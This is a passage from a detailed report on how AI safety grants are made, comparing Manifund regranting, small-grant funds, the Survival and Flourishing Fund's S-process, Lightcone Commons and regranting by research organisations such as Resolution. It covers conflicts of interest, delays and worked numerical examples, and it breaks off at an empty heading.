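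Manifund replied that large funders consider impact when they decide how much to give, so the size of a grant is some evidence of impact. It also expects opinions about past work to converge over time, and would like independent estimates of cost-effectiveness. These points are fair, but they support a much weaker claim than a 53-fold return. In Manifund's demonstration, the value of Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, fell as Coefficient withdrew its support. That drop may reflect only one funder's change of mind.

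The regrantors have no market in which to sell their share anyway. *What happened to impact markets* reports that Manifund's founder offered a session on impact markets at a 2026 conference where several well-known supporters of the idea were speakers, but nobody signed up. The $7.6 million therefore paid for no further grants.

The calculation also leaves out what would have happened without the regrantors. Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have won its money from SFF anyway, but Hoogland was "pretty sure" that the regrantors' public support played a significant role in the SFF grant. If the first grant only let Timaeus start sooner, a better estimate would start with the time it saved.

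Suppose the grant put Timaeus permanently three months ahead. Coefficient gave it $3.5 million in 2025, so three months of work at that scale cost about $875,000, or six times the original $143,000. That would still be an excellent result, but this estimate generously assumes that every later grant and hire also came three months sooner. Manifund argues that three months could matter a great deal, because one forecast puts the leading AI company only three months ahead when it automates its research. But a project that starts three months earlier in 2023 may not still be three months ahead several years later.

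Manifund chose Timaeus as its example after seeing the result, and says it may be the best AI safety grant anyone made in 2023. It defends the choice by arguing that a few great successes can justify all the failures, as they do for startup investors. But one exceptional success is weak evidence of how often to expect another. If 201 projects produce one, standard statistical methods put the underlying rate anywhere between about one in 8,000 and one in 36. A donor to the 2026 round could therefore reasonably hope for another Timaeus but should not count on one.

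Timaeus also succeeded, by this measure, because it joined a very large organisation. If funders give such organisations more than their work deserves, the 53-fold figure includes that excess as a benefit of regranting. Manifund promotes regranting as a way to start independent groups instead of concentrating talent in large charities, but Timaeus, which its most celebrated grant helped to start, stayed independent for less than three years.

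### Conflicts of interest

A regrantor who knows the applicants well can judge them quickly, but is also more likely to be their friend, employer or colleague. In 2023 a reader complained that Rachel Weinberg, who had just married Chen, had received a $50,000 budget despite having little relevant experience. Chen replied that he had consulted the charity's advisers before hiring her. He said that he and Weinberg both worked on the website and needed budgets to test it, and that readers could judge her grants for themselves. She later became one of the four who funded Timaeus, which counts in favour of her judgement but doesn't show that she was selected fairly.

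Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, used $250,000 of his regranting budget for a publication his own organisation was starting. Richardson thought this a reasonable use of money but a poor use of regranting. Donors can support Hendrycks's organisation directly, and they give him a budget so that he will find other people's projects. Hendrycks disputed the criticism because the publication was only two weeks old. He pointed to an earlier $190,000 regrant with similar features, which paid for a set of questions that researchers now widely use to test whether they have removed dangerous knowledge from AI models.

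The earlier grant shows that money can do good despite a conflict of interest. Manifund does not forbid such grants, though Richardson thinks they deserve extra scepticism. Requiring a second regrantor's approval whenever someone funds their own organisation would be safer. These cases are probably rare enough that the delay would not matter much.

Regrantors who work at AI companies have a subtler conflict of interest. Hubinger and Hume both work at Anthropic, and they funded Apollo, which tests Anthropic's models. Manifund's list of people it would like as regrantors in 2026 has six names in its category for AI company employees, and five of them work at Anthropic. Manifund says it looks for people from competing companies. It also publishes every grant, so outsiders could notice if regrantors favoured their employers, but it would be much harder to notice if no regrantor chose to fund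 a critic of Anthropic.

Manifund's staff matter too, because all the money passes through its accounts. *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund* (Chen and Carol, September 2026) announced the hiring of Ellison, who ran FTX's sister trading firm and was released from prison in January 2026. She had already worked at Manifund for two months as "Carol" and had built a tool that found several wrongly recorded transactions. Chen wrote that he felt indebted to the Future Fund, believed in second chances and valued her financial skills.

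One reader objected that most of these reasons were personal and asked whether Chen had considered anyone else. Chen admitted that the pseudonym had compromised Manifund's transparency and invited critics to inspect its published accounts and code. But many donors delegate because they have no time for such checks, so they need to trust Manifund's judgement more than most.

### Reliance on personal networks

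Regrantors are useful because of the people they know, so regrantors who know the same people will keep finding the same projects. Manifund's 2026 list names 34 people, some of whom had not yet agreed. At least 15 had been regrantors before, and four were successful recipients of earlier grants. Only one person, a student on leave to work at the Berkeley AI safety centre Constellation, is listed under the heading for people with interesting networks. Manifund admits it needs more people in this category.

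Manifund's regrants do reach other places. Joel Becker gave $150,000 to Lyptus Research, a new group in Sydney, and Ryan Kidd paid for travel to New Zealand's first AI safety conference. Anyone can also post a proposal on the website, as Neuronpedia did. Manifund is considering a referral scheme and a database of everyone in AI safety that a language model could search for likely applicants. Both would help people the field already knows a little, but they would do less for someone in Lagos or Jakarta who has never heard of Manifund, unless Manifund also gives a budget to somebody who works there.

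### One person's decision

Each regrantor can approve a project that all the others would reject. Suppose that 13 regrantors consider a harmful project, and that each independently has a 5 percent chance of mistaking it for a good one. The chance that at least one of them funds it is

1 − 0.95¹³

or 49 percent. If two regrantors have to agree, the chance falls to 14 percent.

The same rule would block good but unusual ideas. If each regrantor has a 10 percent chance of seeing the merit in one, there is a 75 percent chance that at least one will, but only a 38 percent chance that at least two will. Manifund accepts the risk of mistakes because it wants to make speculative grants that a committee would turn down. That makes sense for a few months of mathematics, where failure wastes little more than the money, but less sense for political campaigns or research with dangerous uses, where one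 regrantor's mistake could harm people who had no part in the decision.

Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, made one such grant of $100,000 to SaferAI, a policy group working in Europe. Richardson feared that its inexperienced leaders were expanding too fast. Gleave replied that SaferAI was one of very few such groups to have gained any influence in the European Union, and that it could not take Coefficient's money. Richardson admitted that he knew little about the team, so a rule letting him veto the grant might have led to a worse decision.

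Chen suggested in 2023 that speed should come first for grants below about $20,000, and that a vote made sense above perhaps $100,000. This division is sensible because most regrants are small enough to be made quickly. The three grants that Richardson thought were a poor fit were all for $100,000 or more and came from a single regrantor.

### After the first grant

A regrantor with $50,000 cannot pay one experienced researcher for a full year. The project then needs follow-on funding, and a large funder may have no time to assess it. Manifund's best-known successes all found later funders, but Manifund chose them as examples partly because they did. Nobody has published how many of the 201 project teams looked for more money and failed to get it.

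Some regrants already go to groups that are short of money. Apart Research, which trains people in AI safety, made an urgent appeal when its funding was about to end in June 2025, and regrantors gave $115,000 of the $135,000 it raised. Gavin Leech, one of the regrantors, said that three similar groups had also struggled to get institutional funding. In such cases, regranting keeps a group running for a few more months but does not solve its funding problem.

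Even funders who like a project may wait for someone else to pay, which Manifund calls "funder chicken". Chen recalls that regrantors did this with Timaeus and Apollo. Everyone thought both organisations were good, but nobody knew whose budget the money should come from.

Manifund answers that public explanations help the next funder. Hoogland's account supports this. The history of Leech's *Shallow review of AI safety 2024* also supports it, but less strongly than Manifund suggests. In Richardson's fuller account, regrantors gave $9,000, Coefficient added $5,000 and other donors gave $12,000, whereas Manifund claims that its publicity led Coefficient to fund the rest. Coefficient also declined to pay for a version for policymakers. A regrant can attract a large funder's attention, but it doesn't oblige that funder to keep funding the work. A donor who wants small groups to last could keep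 part of a regranting budget for second grants.

### Regrants to established organisations

Regrantors often choose organisations that every large funder already knows. In the 2025 round, five regrantors gave $365,000 to Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, and four gave $135,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure. Together the two received a quarter of all the money. Nanda had invited Forethought to apply. Marius Hobbhahn gave Lightcone $25,000, about half of his remaining budget, although he had meant to spend it on individual researchers. He thought Lightcone's conference centre, Lighthaven, was worth supporting.

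Regrantors are busy and may know of few new projects, so a familiar organisation is an easy choice. Regranting then reproduces the advantage it was meant to reduce, that of known organisations. Chen defends such grants by arguing that an organisation with a good record can sometimes use an extra dollar better than a new one. Large funders may also reject an organisation for reasons other than its quality, such as the risk to their own reputation. Lauren Mangla and Thomas Larsen both said that Lightcone had trouble getting money from the usual sources.

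That is a good argument for funding Lightcone, because Coefficient had reduced its support and a regrantor's money probably replaced little that Coefficient would have given. It applies less clearly to Forethought. Alexandra Bates, who gave it $50,000, thought it seemed "at least somewhat funding constrained", but a shortage of money does not show that large funders had refused it for reasons other than quality. A limit of $1 million is easy to apply, but it excludes larger groups that have lost one funder's support and still admits new ones that other funders want to support. A regrantor would do better to ask who else has considered the project and why they have not funded it.

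## Pooled funds and grant rounds for small projects

A donor who does not want to rely on one regrantor's judgement can give to a pooled fund, whose managers choose the grants, or pay for a grant round, in which several assessors compare the same applicants. Both depend mainly on open applications, so a researcher who knows none of the assessors still has a chance. But most of these funds have very few people to read the applications.

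### Funds with very few staff

The Long-Term Future Fund began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism. It gives $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals, independent researchers and new projects. One of its managers has argued that hardly anyone else does this consistently, because most large funders won't consider grants below a few hundred thousand dollars. The same manager estimates that $1 million a year funds about ten people. More than two-thirds of the trainees in a typical MATS cohort applied to the fund.

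The fund, now called the Transformative AI Fund, has the equivalent of one full-time employee and gave less in 2025 than in earlier years. In mid-2026 it was in transition, applicants faced possible delays, and it had not published a report on its grants for a long time.

Even a modest shortage of staff can cause long delays. As an invented example, suppose that one grantmaker can assess 300 applications a year, at six hours each, and that 400 arrive. The queue grows by 100 a year, so a new applicant waits four months after the first year and eight months after the second. Adding a second grantmaker for a third of the hours would stop the queue from growing but would not shorten it. The fund has not said exactly what caused its own delays. The wait is hardest on people without a salary, who may take another job before the answer comes. Others apply to several funders at once, which gives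 every funder more to read.

The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund also has about one member of staff, but it gives far more. JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at the investment firm BlackRock, founded it in 2023 to pool several donors' money and fill urgent gaps quickly. If it gives $40 million in 2026, as Manifund expects, that is about $22,000 per staff hour, nearly three times Coefficient Giving's rate. At that rate, a 40-hour assessment would make sense only for grants above about $890,000.

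To reach small projects, a fund like Zhang's has to decide within a few hours or let somebody else choose. Zhang's fund partly relies on others to choose. It makes grants through Manifund, and the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists it as a partner in the Alignment Project, a £27 million programme for alignment research that chose its first 60 grantees from more than 800 applications. The fund can therefore contribute to dozens of research grants without assessing each one.

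### Grants of $5,000 to $50,000

In 2026 a small team led by the software entrepreneur Matt Brooks started grantmaking.ai, a public database of AI safety projects that need money. To test it, the team launched a $1 million grant round with Manifund, funded by an individual donor. Grants in the round range from $5,000 to $50,000 because large institutions struggle to assess such small sums cost-effectively, even though a grant of this size can pay for several months of an independent researcher's work. At Coefficient's rate of $7,900 an hour, a $5,000 grant justifies only 38 minutes of a grantmaker's time.

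The team hopes to decide within weeks. Applicants can import a proposal they have already posted on Manifund. All applications, reviews and decisions are public, so other funders can read a review instead of repeating the work, but people who cannot discuss their plans or circumstances in public might not apply.

The first three reviewers, Ryan Kidd, Gavin Leech and Marcus Abramovitch, are all Manifund regrantors, so the round gives more applicants access to existing judges without adding new ones. If it goes well, the team wants to distribute about $1 million a month, which would be more than Manifund expects to distribute in 2026.

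### How the S-process divides the money

SFF uses a method that lets assessors disagree and still spend one budget. The AI researcher Andrew Critch developed it with Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure. The S stands for "simulation", because an app shows where the money would go under different choices, as Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF's "S-process" for making grant recommendations* explains. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) describes what the assessors and the funder enter. In outline, the process works like this:

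1. Each assessor states how much good each further dollar would do for each applicant. The value normally falls as the applicant receives more.
2. The funder states, in the same way, how valuable it would be to let each assessor direct another dollar.
3. The software gives the next sum to the assessor with the highest remaining value for the funder. It then assigns that sum to the applicant with the highest remaining value for that assessor, counting money the applicant has already received.
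4. It repeats this until the budget runs out.
5. The assessors discuss the result and revise their values, and the software calculates again. The funder can make final changes.

Suppose a funder has $300,000 and allocates it in steps of $50,000. Two assessors, Ana and Ben, consider a laboratory, a training course and a researcher who works alone. The table shows the value each person puts on each further $50,000. (All the numbers are invented.)

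| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funder, for Ana's choices | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Funder, for Ben's choices | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ana, for the laboratory | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Ana, for the course | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ana, for the researcher | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben, for the laboratory | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben, for the course | 6 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
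| Ben, for the researcher | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The funder's six highest values are 10, 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4, which give Ana four turns and Ben two.

| Step | Assessor | Recipient | Value to the assessor | Recipient's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | Laboratory | 10 | $50,000 |
| 2 | Ana | Laboratory | 9 | $100,000 |
| 3 | Ben | Researcher | 8 | $50,000 |
| 4 | Ana | Laboratory | 8 | $150,000 |
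| 5 | Ben | Course | 6 | $50,000 |
| 6 | Ana | Laboratory | 7 | $200,000 |

The researcher receives $50,000 although Ana thinks the project is worthless. If the funder had averaged the two assessors' values, the researcher's first $50,000 would have scored 4, less than the 4.5 for the laboratory's fourth $50,000. The laboratory would have received $200,000, the course $100,000 and the researcher nothing. Requiring both assessors to approve a grant would also have excluded the researcher.

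Ben can do this with little trust from the funder. He would still direct $50,000 if the funder valued his first choice above 1, the value of Ana's sixth choice. The funder's confidence in each assessor's choices falls as that assessor spends more, so an assessor with unusual views will usually get some money to direct.

### What one enthusiast can do

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) says it designed its process to favour projects that at least one assessor is excited about. Its 2024 results fit that description. That year it divided its assessors into a main track of six people and two tracks of three, one concerned with freedom and the other with fairness. Of the 80 organisations it lists for 2024, 36 received their whole recommendation from a single track. Several assessors within that track may have agreed, so this doesn't prove that one person was responsible.

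One enthusiast can also get a bad project funded. The $119,000 grant to the Charter Cities Institute came entirely from the freedom track, and two assessors publicly disowned it. The process made the disagreement visible but did not stop the grant, although Tallinn could have stopped it as the funder.

SFF also includes an artificial assessor that averages the other assessors' values. In 2025 this assessor allocated $3.58 million, about a tenth of the total. Three established organisations, FAR.AI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, received 42 percent of that money. One would expect this if many assessors know and moderately like the same organisations, while small applicants depend on a few strong supporters.

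Another rule may have helped organisations that already had donors. In 2025 SFF introduced matching pledges, which it pays only when a recipient raises money elsewhere. Applicants who accepted them got a boost because the software counted the outside money as part of the benefit. These pledges made up $9.7 million, or 28 percent of the round. An organisation with a fundraiser and a list of past supporters can collect such a pledge more easily than a group of three researchers.

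Since the assessors state their values in advance, SFF can also calculate which grants a bigger budget would have funded. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) simulates adding either $5 million or $15 million to the round. Manifund's charity, which is not in the main list of 2025 grants, would have received $580,000 of the extra $5 million. Timaeus would have received another $100,000 with the extra $5 million, or another $450,000 with the extra $15 million. Other donors can use these lists without paying for a new assessment.

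### Speculation grants

A full Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) round takes six to eight months. For the main 2026 round, applications closed on 22 April, SFF planned to announce its recommendations in September, and recipients could expect the money by the end of the year. Speculation grants are advances for applicants who cannot wait that long. Tallinn or an SFF adviser gives budgets to trusted individuals called speculators, who can approve requests at any time of year. SFF says most recipients have the money within a month of approval.

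If the panel later recommends more than the advance, SFF subtracts the advance from the new grant. If the panel recommends less, the recipient keeps the advance. SFF settles the speculators' budgets at the next round. A speculator who wants to keep making grants therefore has a reason to predict what the panel will like, which may discourage the most unusual choices.

Speculators also largely decide which applications SFF's panels evaluate. More than 95 percent of the applications the panels have evaluated had already received a speculation grant. A panel member can add an application without one, but this is rare. A small applicant usually has to persuade one speculator before any of the twelve assessors is obliged to consider its application.

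SFF's lists give an unusual chance to compare quick individual decisions with slower collective ones. In 2024, speculation grants to the listed organisations exceeded the panel's recommendations by $850,000, or about 18 percent of the advances. In 2025 the excess was $590,000, about 8 percent. (These totals leave out any applicant that received an advance and then no recommendation at all.)

Two cases account for most of the 2024 excess. A philosophy and AI laboratory at the Australian National University had received $480,000 in speculation grants, and the panel recommended $32,000. The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute had received $260,000, and the panel recommended $53,000. A year later the institute again received more than the panel recommended, $235,000 against $85,000. The speculators may have been too generous, or they may have known something that a hurried panel missed.

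### Two hundred applications in thirty hours

SFF's panels have become very hurried. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has served on four of them, describes the 2026 round in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026). More than 200 applications remained after the speculators' filter, and each assessor was supposed to spend 30 hours in total. Mowshowitz spent longer, as he always has, and had already evaluated many of the applicants, but he still felt "starved for time" and thought the process was clearly breaking down.

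An assessor with 30 hours for 200 applications has nine minutes for each. SFF requires every assessor to skim every application that has a speculation grant. If each skim takes five minutes, skimming all 200 takes almost 17 hours and leaves about 13. An assessor who then spends an hour on each promising applicant can investigate only 13 of the 200, even without attending any meetings. Twelve assessors would together spend 200 hours on skimming.

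Assessors under this pressure have to use rules of thumb. Zvi said that "substantial reliance on heuristics was inevitable" in 2024 and 2025, even though he worked well beyond the required hours. For example, in 2025 he gave low priority to all training and support organisations, partly because he expected other assessors to favour them. That is a reasonable way to divide the work if the others do favour them, but if several assessors make the same guess, good training programmes will miss out on funding.

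Lack of time probably also favours applicants the assessors already know, since assessors have only nine minutes to judge a newcomer. A small applicant can still win funding through the S-process with one strong supporter, but only if someone reads the proposal carefully enough to be persuaded by it.

Small-grant rounds in other fields also have difficulty vetting applications. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports 654 applications and 42 grants. The organisers rejected some very good ideas because they could not examine them closely enough to feel comfortable funding them.

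SFF's budget has grown faster than the time its assessors have. In its main 2026 round, it made 115 grants totalling $63 million. The mean grant was about $550,000, roughly 40 percent more than the year before, so much of the extra money went into larger grants.

### Lightcone Commons

Habryka launched Lightcone Commons in July 2026 to run almost the same method four times a year. He had tried to speed it up before. In *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)*, Habryka (2023) promised an answer within 60 days to most applicants and within 14 days to those who chose a faster option. That round had a budget of $5 million but recommended $9.62 million, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

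*Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) explains how funders on the new platform who want to support the same project split the cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose one funder has $6 million and wants a project to receive $100,000, while another has $3 million and wants it to receive $150,000. They split the first $100,000 two to one, and the second funder pays the remaining $50,000 alone. The first therefore pays about $67,000 and the second about $83,000. This is one answer to the "funder chicken" that regrantors played over Timaeus and Apollo.

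An assessor can still manipulate the arrangement by understating the value of a popular project, leaving others to pay for it and saving money for personal favourites. Zvi thinks people can game the system only in ways that others would notice. He is not a neutral judge of the platform, because he agreed to be one of its assessors, who earn a share of the money they direct.

Habryka also dropped several of SFF's rules. Assessors can ignore applications outside their expertise and do not have to attend meetings. Applicants no longer need a speculation grant, and matching pledges get no automatic boost. An application has only four required parts. Individuals can apply without a fiscal sponsor because the platform provides one if their work counts as charitable, whereas SFF requires them to find their own first.

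Lightcone's staff now do the first sorting, rating each application from one to five stars. One commenter asked whether the staff's personal criteria would determine where the money goes. Assessors can ignore the stars, but an assessor with 200 proposals to read may start with the five-star ones. Habryka is also an assessor, so he needs to keep his own preferences out of the sorting.

The platform charges a fee of 5 percent on top of the grants, about what Manifund asks of large donors. Two-fifths of the fee goes to the assessors. An assessor who directs $1 million earns $20,000, or $400 to $500 an hour for the 40 to 50 hours that Habryka considers the minimum for a newcomer. One $500,000 grant earns an assessor as much as fifty $10,000 grants, which take far longer to assess. The fee therefore brings back the incentive to favour large grants, unless funders choose assessors who resist it.

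Some funders can also use the platform to save their own staff time. The Long-Term Future Fund planned to put about $2 million into the first round, roughly half of what Manifund expects it to give in 2026. Its recent applications also went into the shared pool, so applicants stuck in its queue could get money from other funders. Ought, a nonprofit, sponsors an Epistemics Fund whose applicants automatically enter the standard round, according to Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*.

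By mid-November 2026, Lightcone Commons had decided its first round of grants. Habryka had expected to distribute $15–25 million, but Manifund's November bulletin reports a total of $45 million for the platform that year. Most of that presumably came from the first round, because Habryka did not expect to finish the second until January 2027. The total doesn't show whether small applicants did better than they do at SFF.

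A commenter complained that applicants might wait two to five months for a decision, far longer than in the startup world. Habryka answered that only the first round would close to new applications while the assessors worked, and that the average wait would then be about two months. He also hopes to switch to monthly rounds in early 2027, which he thinks would shorten the average wait to two or three weeks.

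For projects that cannot wait that long, funders can give budgets to "direct grantors", who decide alone and immediately. If a direct grantor advances a project $10,000, the first $10,000 awarded to the project in the next round goes back into the grantor's budget. Habryka wants most successful applicants to receive part of their money this way within one or two weeks of applying. Like speculation grants, this would combine individual regranting with a panel, but projects would not need an individual's approval to enter the round.

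### Panels compared with individual budgets

| Route | Usual wait | Size of grants | Who can get a grant approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifund regrantor | As little as a week | Mean about $15,400 | One regrantor |
| grantmaking.ai | Weeks (the goal) | $5,000–$50,000 | A few reviewers |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Varies, delays in 2026 | $5,000–$200,000 | The fund's managers |
| SFF speculation grant | Up to a month after approval | $10,000–$520,000 in 2025 | One speculator |
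| SFF main round | About five months | Median about $240,000 in 2025 | One keen assessor, if the funder agrees |
| Lightcone Commons | About two months | No fixed range | One keen assessor, if a funder agrees |

A panel needs much less expert time than regrantors do to direct the same amount of money, so each dollar gets far less attention. If SFF's twelve assessors had spent 30 hours each in 2026, they would have used about three hours per grant and directed $175,000 per hour. If they had all spent three times as long, the figures would have been nine hours and $58,000. Manifund's regrantors use about seven hours per grant but direct only around $2,300 per hour, because their grants are so much smaller.

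Manifund's bulletin puts SFF's staffing, including administration, at the equivalent of ten full-time staff, or about 18,000 hours a year. It expects SFF to give $64 million in 2026, which works out to about $3,600 per hour of work, less than half of Coefficient's rate. The comparison is a little unfair to SFF because some of those hours go into separate rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement. Still, organising a panel of outside experts takes a lot of work.

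Panels protect less against mistakes than they seem to, at least when they use the S-process. Any one of twelve assessors can get a project funded, so a harmful project is almost as likely to find a supporter as it would be among thirteen regrantors. The main safeguards are that other assessors can object before the grant is paid and that the funder makes the final decision. At Lightcone Commons, no assessor or funder can block a grant that another funder wants to make, so a donor who defers to one assessor without reading the objections loses much of this protection.

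Most SFF grants are too large for someone who needs a few months' pay. SFF recommended less than $50,000 for 12 of its 80 recipients in 2024 and for only 5 of 88 in 2025. Its rounds suit a young organisation that already has a few staff and a fiscal sponsor. A researcher who needs $10,000 has a better chance with a regrantor or grantmaking.ai, which a donor could support with a small part of the money they would otherwise give to a panel.

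## Large research organisations as regrantors

A funder can also reach small groups by making one large grant to an organisation it already supports, which then passes part of the money on. The funder's staff assess one proposal instead of dozens. The people who choose the smaller grants know the research well because they do it themselves, but they may also be competing with the applicants.

### Resolution's regranting budget

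At its launch, Resolution mentioned regranting only as a possibility. A month later, it had a "small regranting budget" in its base grant. It plans to use this budget to pay for outside alignment research and for shared infrastructure that its own work depends on.

Resolution did not announce the size of this budget, how it would choose recipients or who would decide. There was no sign of any awards or published rules by early December 2026. Resolution was busy hiring its own staff during those months, so the lack of news may mean little.

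Even a small share of the grant would matter to small groups. The real share is unknown, but if Resolution passed on 5 percent of the $108 million base, it would distribute $5.4 million, slightly more than the $5.1 million that Manifund's regrantors gave between 2023 and mid-2026. That would pay for 108 grants of $50,000. At 1 percent, the budget would be about the size of grantmaking.ai's first round.

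Some of the money may go to infrastructure instead of small research groups. Large organisations have good reason to pay for shared tools because they use them most. Suppose, using invented figures, that a software library costs $300,000 a year to maintain and saves each researcher who uses it $10,000 a year. An organisation of sixty researchers saves $600,000, so it would pay the full cost alone. A group of five saves only $50,000 and would never do so. The small group then gets the library free, but the large organisation decides which libraries to support.

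### The Alignment Project

The closest precedent is the Alignment Project, which Geoffrey Irving's alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute ran before several of its members left to found Resolution. The institute funded other people's alignment research while doing its own, as Resolution plans to do.

The applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101 applications and funded 60 projects in eight countries, as the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports. Awards ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000, for a total of £27 million.

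The Alignment Project's *Application Guidance* describes how selection was meant to work. Applicants first submitted a short expression of interest, including up to 500 words on the problem and 200 on the budget. The institute assessed it for relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the team's ability to deliver. Shortlisted applicants then spent four weeks improving their proposals, each with a research sponsor, an expert assigned by the institute. A panel independent of the sponsors made the final assessment.

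A research sponsor could greatly help someone who had never applied for an alignment grant, but the terms suited established institutions better than new groups. Only universities, registered nonprofits and companies could apply, and the project normally paid monthly in arrears, after recipients had reported on agreed milestones. A group that spends £25,000 a month and waits two months for each payment needs £50,000 of its own to keep going, which a university can easily cover but a new nonprofit may not have. The project would consider one advance payment, but only in exceptional cases.

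The three projects the institute highlighted came from LawZero, professors at Yale and MIT, and researchers at Stanford. The Alignment Project is therefore good evidence that a research organisation can run a large open competition, but weaker evidence that doing so gets money to small organisations.

AI companies supplied part of the fund. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. According to Business Today, OpenAI said the money would not influence the selection and would only let the project support more of the proposals that had passed. OpenAI announced its contribution in the same week as the first awards, so it probably had little chance to affect them. However, the guidance allowed each funder to score applications by its own criteria. Anthropic had backed the project from the start and could have scored first-round applications this way, but it is not clear whether it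 did.

In February 2026 the institute planned to open a second round that summer. By August, the Alignment Project was telling applicants that a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely, though the institute still expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason. The departure of people who had run the first round may have contributed, but that is a guess. A small group that depends on a research organisation for grants can lose its funding when the organisation's staff or priorities change, even if the group's work is going well.

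### BlueDot Impact and Kairos

Training organisations can also regrant money, and they don't compete with their grantees for research results. BlueDot Impact started making grants in 2026, with roughly $3.5 million in rapid grants and about $5.6 million in career transition grants. It has made almost four times as many grants in one year as Manifund's regrantors made in three. BlueDot may already know some applicants from its courses, which saves time but could also give its own students an edge over equally good applicants it doesn't know.

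Kairos, which runs training programmes and supports university AI safety groups, received $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years. According to Kairos (2026), it had three staff in January and 12 when it announced the funding. It already funds student groups through its Pathfinder programme and plans to pay regional organisers to look after several groups each.

Kairos will also use the grant to help start new organisations. Its incubator, Kairos Labs, is due to open in early 2027 and will give founders practical help and strategic advice. Kairos thinks existing incubators leave a gap in support for non-technical projects whose founders already know the field well. A separate team will have a large budget for opportunities that may not last long. Kairos has not said how much of the $50 million will go to outside projects, and much of its plan is to expand its own programmes and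 staff.

An incubator has a different conflict of interest from a research organisation. It helps design the projects it supports, so it may find it hard to admit that one has failed. Kairos thanks Coefficient's staff for "substantially shaping the strategy" behind its plans. Coefficient has handed over much of the work of finding projects, but its view of what the field needs still influences which ones Kairos looks for.

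### What a research organisation might favour

Resolution's main strength as a regrantor is that its researchers can often tell quickly whether a piece of alignment theory is promising. Their time is expensive, but reviewing a proposal would cost much less than the grant. If Resolution spends its full $160 million on sixty staff over three years (another assumption), each hour of their time costs about $490, including computing, so ten hours on a $50,000 proposal would cost about $5,000. The more serious problem is that reviewing takes up the time of experienced researchers, who are scarce.

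Expertise can also come with a preference for one's own approach. Suppose that a regrantor has to pick the better of two proposals. A generalist picks correctly 60 percent of the time. A specialist picks correctly 80 percent of the time when the better proposal fits the specialist's own research, but only 40 percent of the time when it does not. If x is the share of cases in which the better proposal lies outside the specialist's research, the specialist's overall chance of picking correctly is

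0.8(1 − x) + 0.4x = 0.8 − 0.4x

which is higher than the generalist's 60 percent only while x is below one half. The percentages are invented, but they suggest where Resolution should give grants. It is interested in several branches of alignment theory, from learning theory to game theory, and is probably a better judge of them than most funders are. It has no such advantage in AI policy. It may also be a poor judge of researchers who think that theory will come too late to help.

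Resolution has a reason to resist this preference, because it hopes that supporting other independent organisations will help keep its own research from becoming too uniform. A grant to a group that shares all of Resolution's assumptions would do little to prevent that. Still, a research director will find it easier to argue for a grant that fills a gap in a project than for one that challenges the project.

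Resolution is still hiring, and it may also end up hiring the people it funds. A grant lets it watch a researcher work for a year, which is more informative than an interview. Something similar has already happened with Timaeus. It received money from the UK AI Security Institute, and its leaders later founded Resolution with members of the institute's alignment team. There is no sign that the institute funded Timaeus with this in mind, and the researchers may well achieve more as colleagues, but the field now has one fewer independent group.

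Grants to junior researchers would avoid most of this problem, because Resolution plans to hire only experienced people. In its launch announcement, it asked for ideas on how the field could create postdoc-like positions for younger researchers with their own agendas. Its regranting budget could fund some of these positions at universities or small nonprofits.

It is harder for a research organisation to judge its rivals and critics. When Resolution tries to raise its next, larger round, small theory groups will be asking many of the same funders for money, so a regrant to one of them helps a competitor. A group that found serious errors in automated alignment research would greatly help the field, but it could also make that round harder to raise. Resolution says it will look for such obstacles itself and make them public, which is reassuring, but it would still be choosing which other groups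 get funding to look for them.

Applicants may change their behaviour too. A researcher who hopes for a grant from Resolution has a reason to soften criticism of its work. Applicants also reveal unpublished ideas to people who could use them. Academic reviewers see competitors' proposals too, but they don't usually all work for the organisation that pays the grant.

### What US law requires

US charity law deals mainly with misuse of the money. Under the Internal Revenue Service's Revenue Ruling 68-489 (1968), a charity may give money to a person or organisation without charitable status if it keeps control over how the recipient uses the money and keeps records showing that the money served a charitable purpose. In practice the charity reviews the project, signs a grant agreement and asks for reports. A grant to another public charity needs less supervision because the recipient has the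 same duty to use the money for charitable purposes.

The charity also has to decide for itself who receives the money. If the original donor picked the final recipients and the charity only forwarded the money, the tax authorities could treat the donor as having made the grants directly. This matters most to private foundations, which must follow stricter rules on checks and reporting when they fund an organisation that is not a public charity.

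If Resolution is a US charity, it could ask outsiders to rank applicants, but it would remain responsible for the grants. The law restricts deals that enrich directors, senior staff or their families, but it does not stop a research organisation from preferring projects that help its own research. Regrantors and their funders therefore need separate rules for that.

A charity's annual tax return lists the US organisations that received more than $5,000 from the charity that year. However, the return often appears many months after the grants, and it reports grants to individuals only as totals. A public list of awards and the reasons for them, like Manifund's, would be much more useful to other funders.

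### Rules against favouritism

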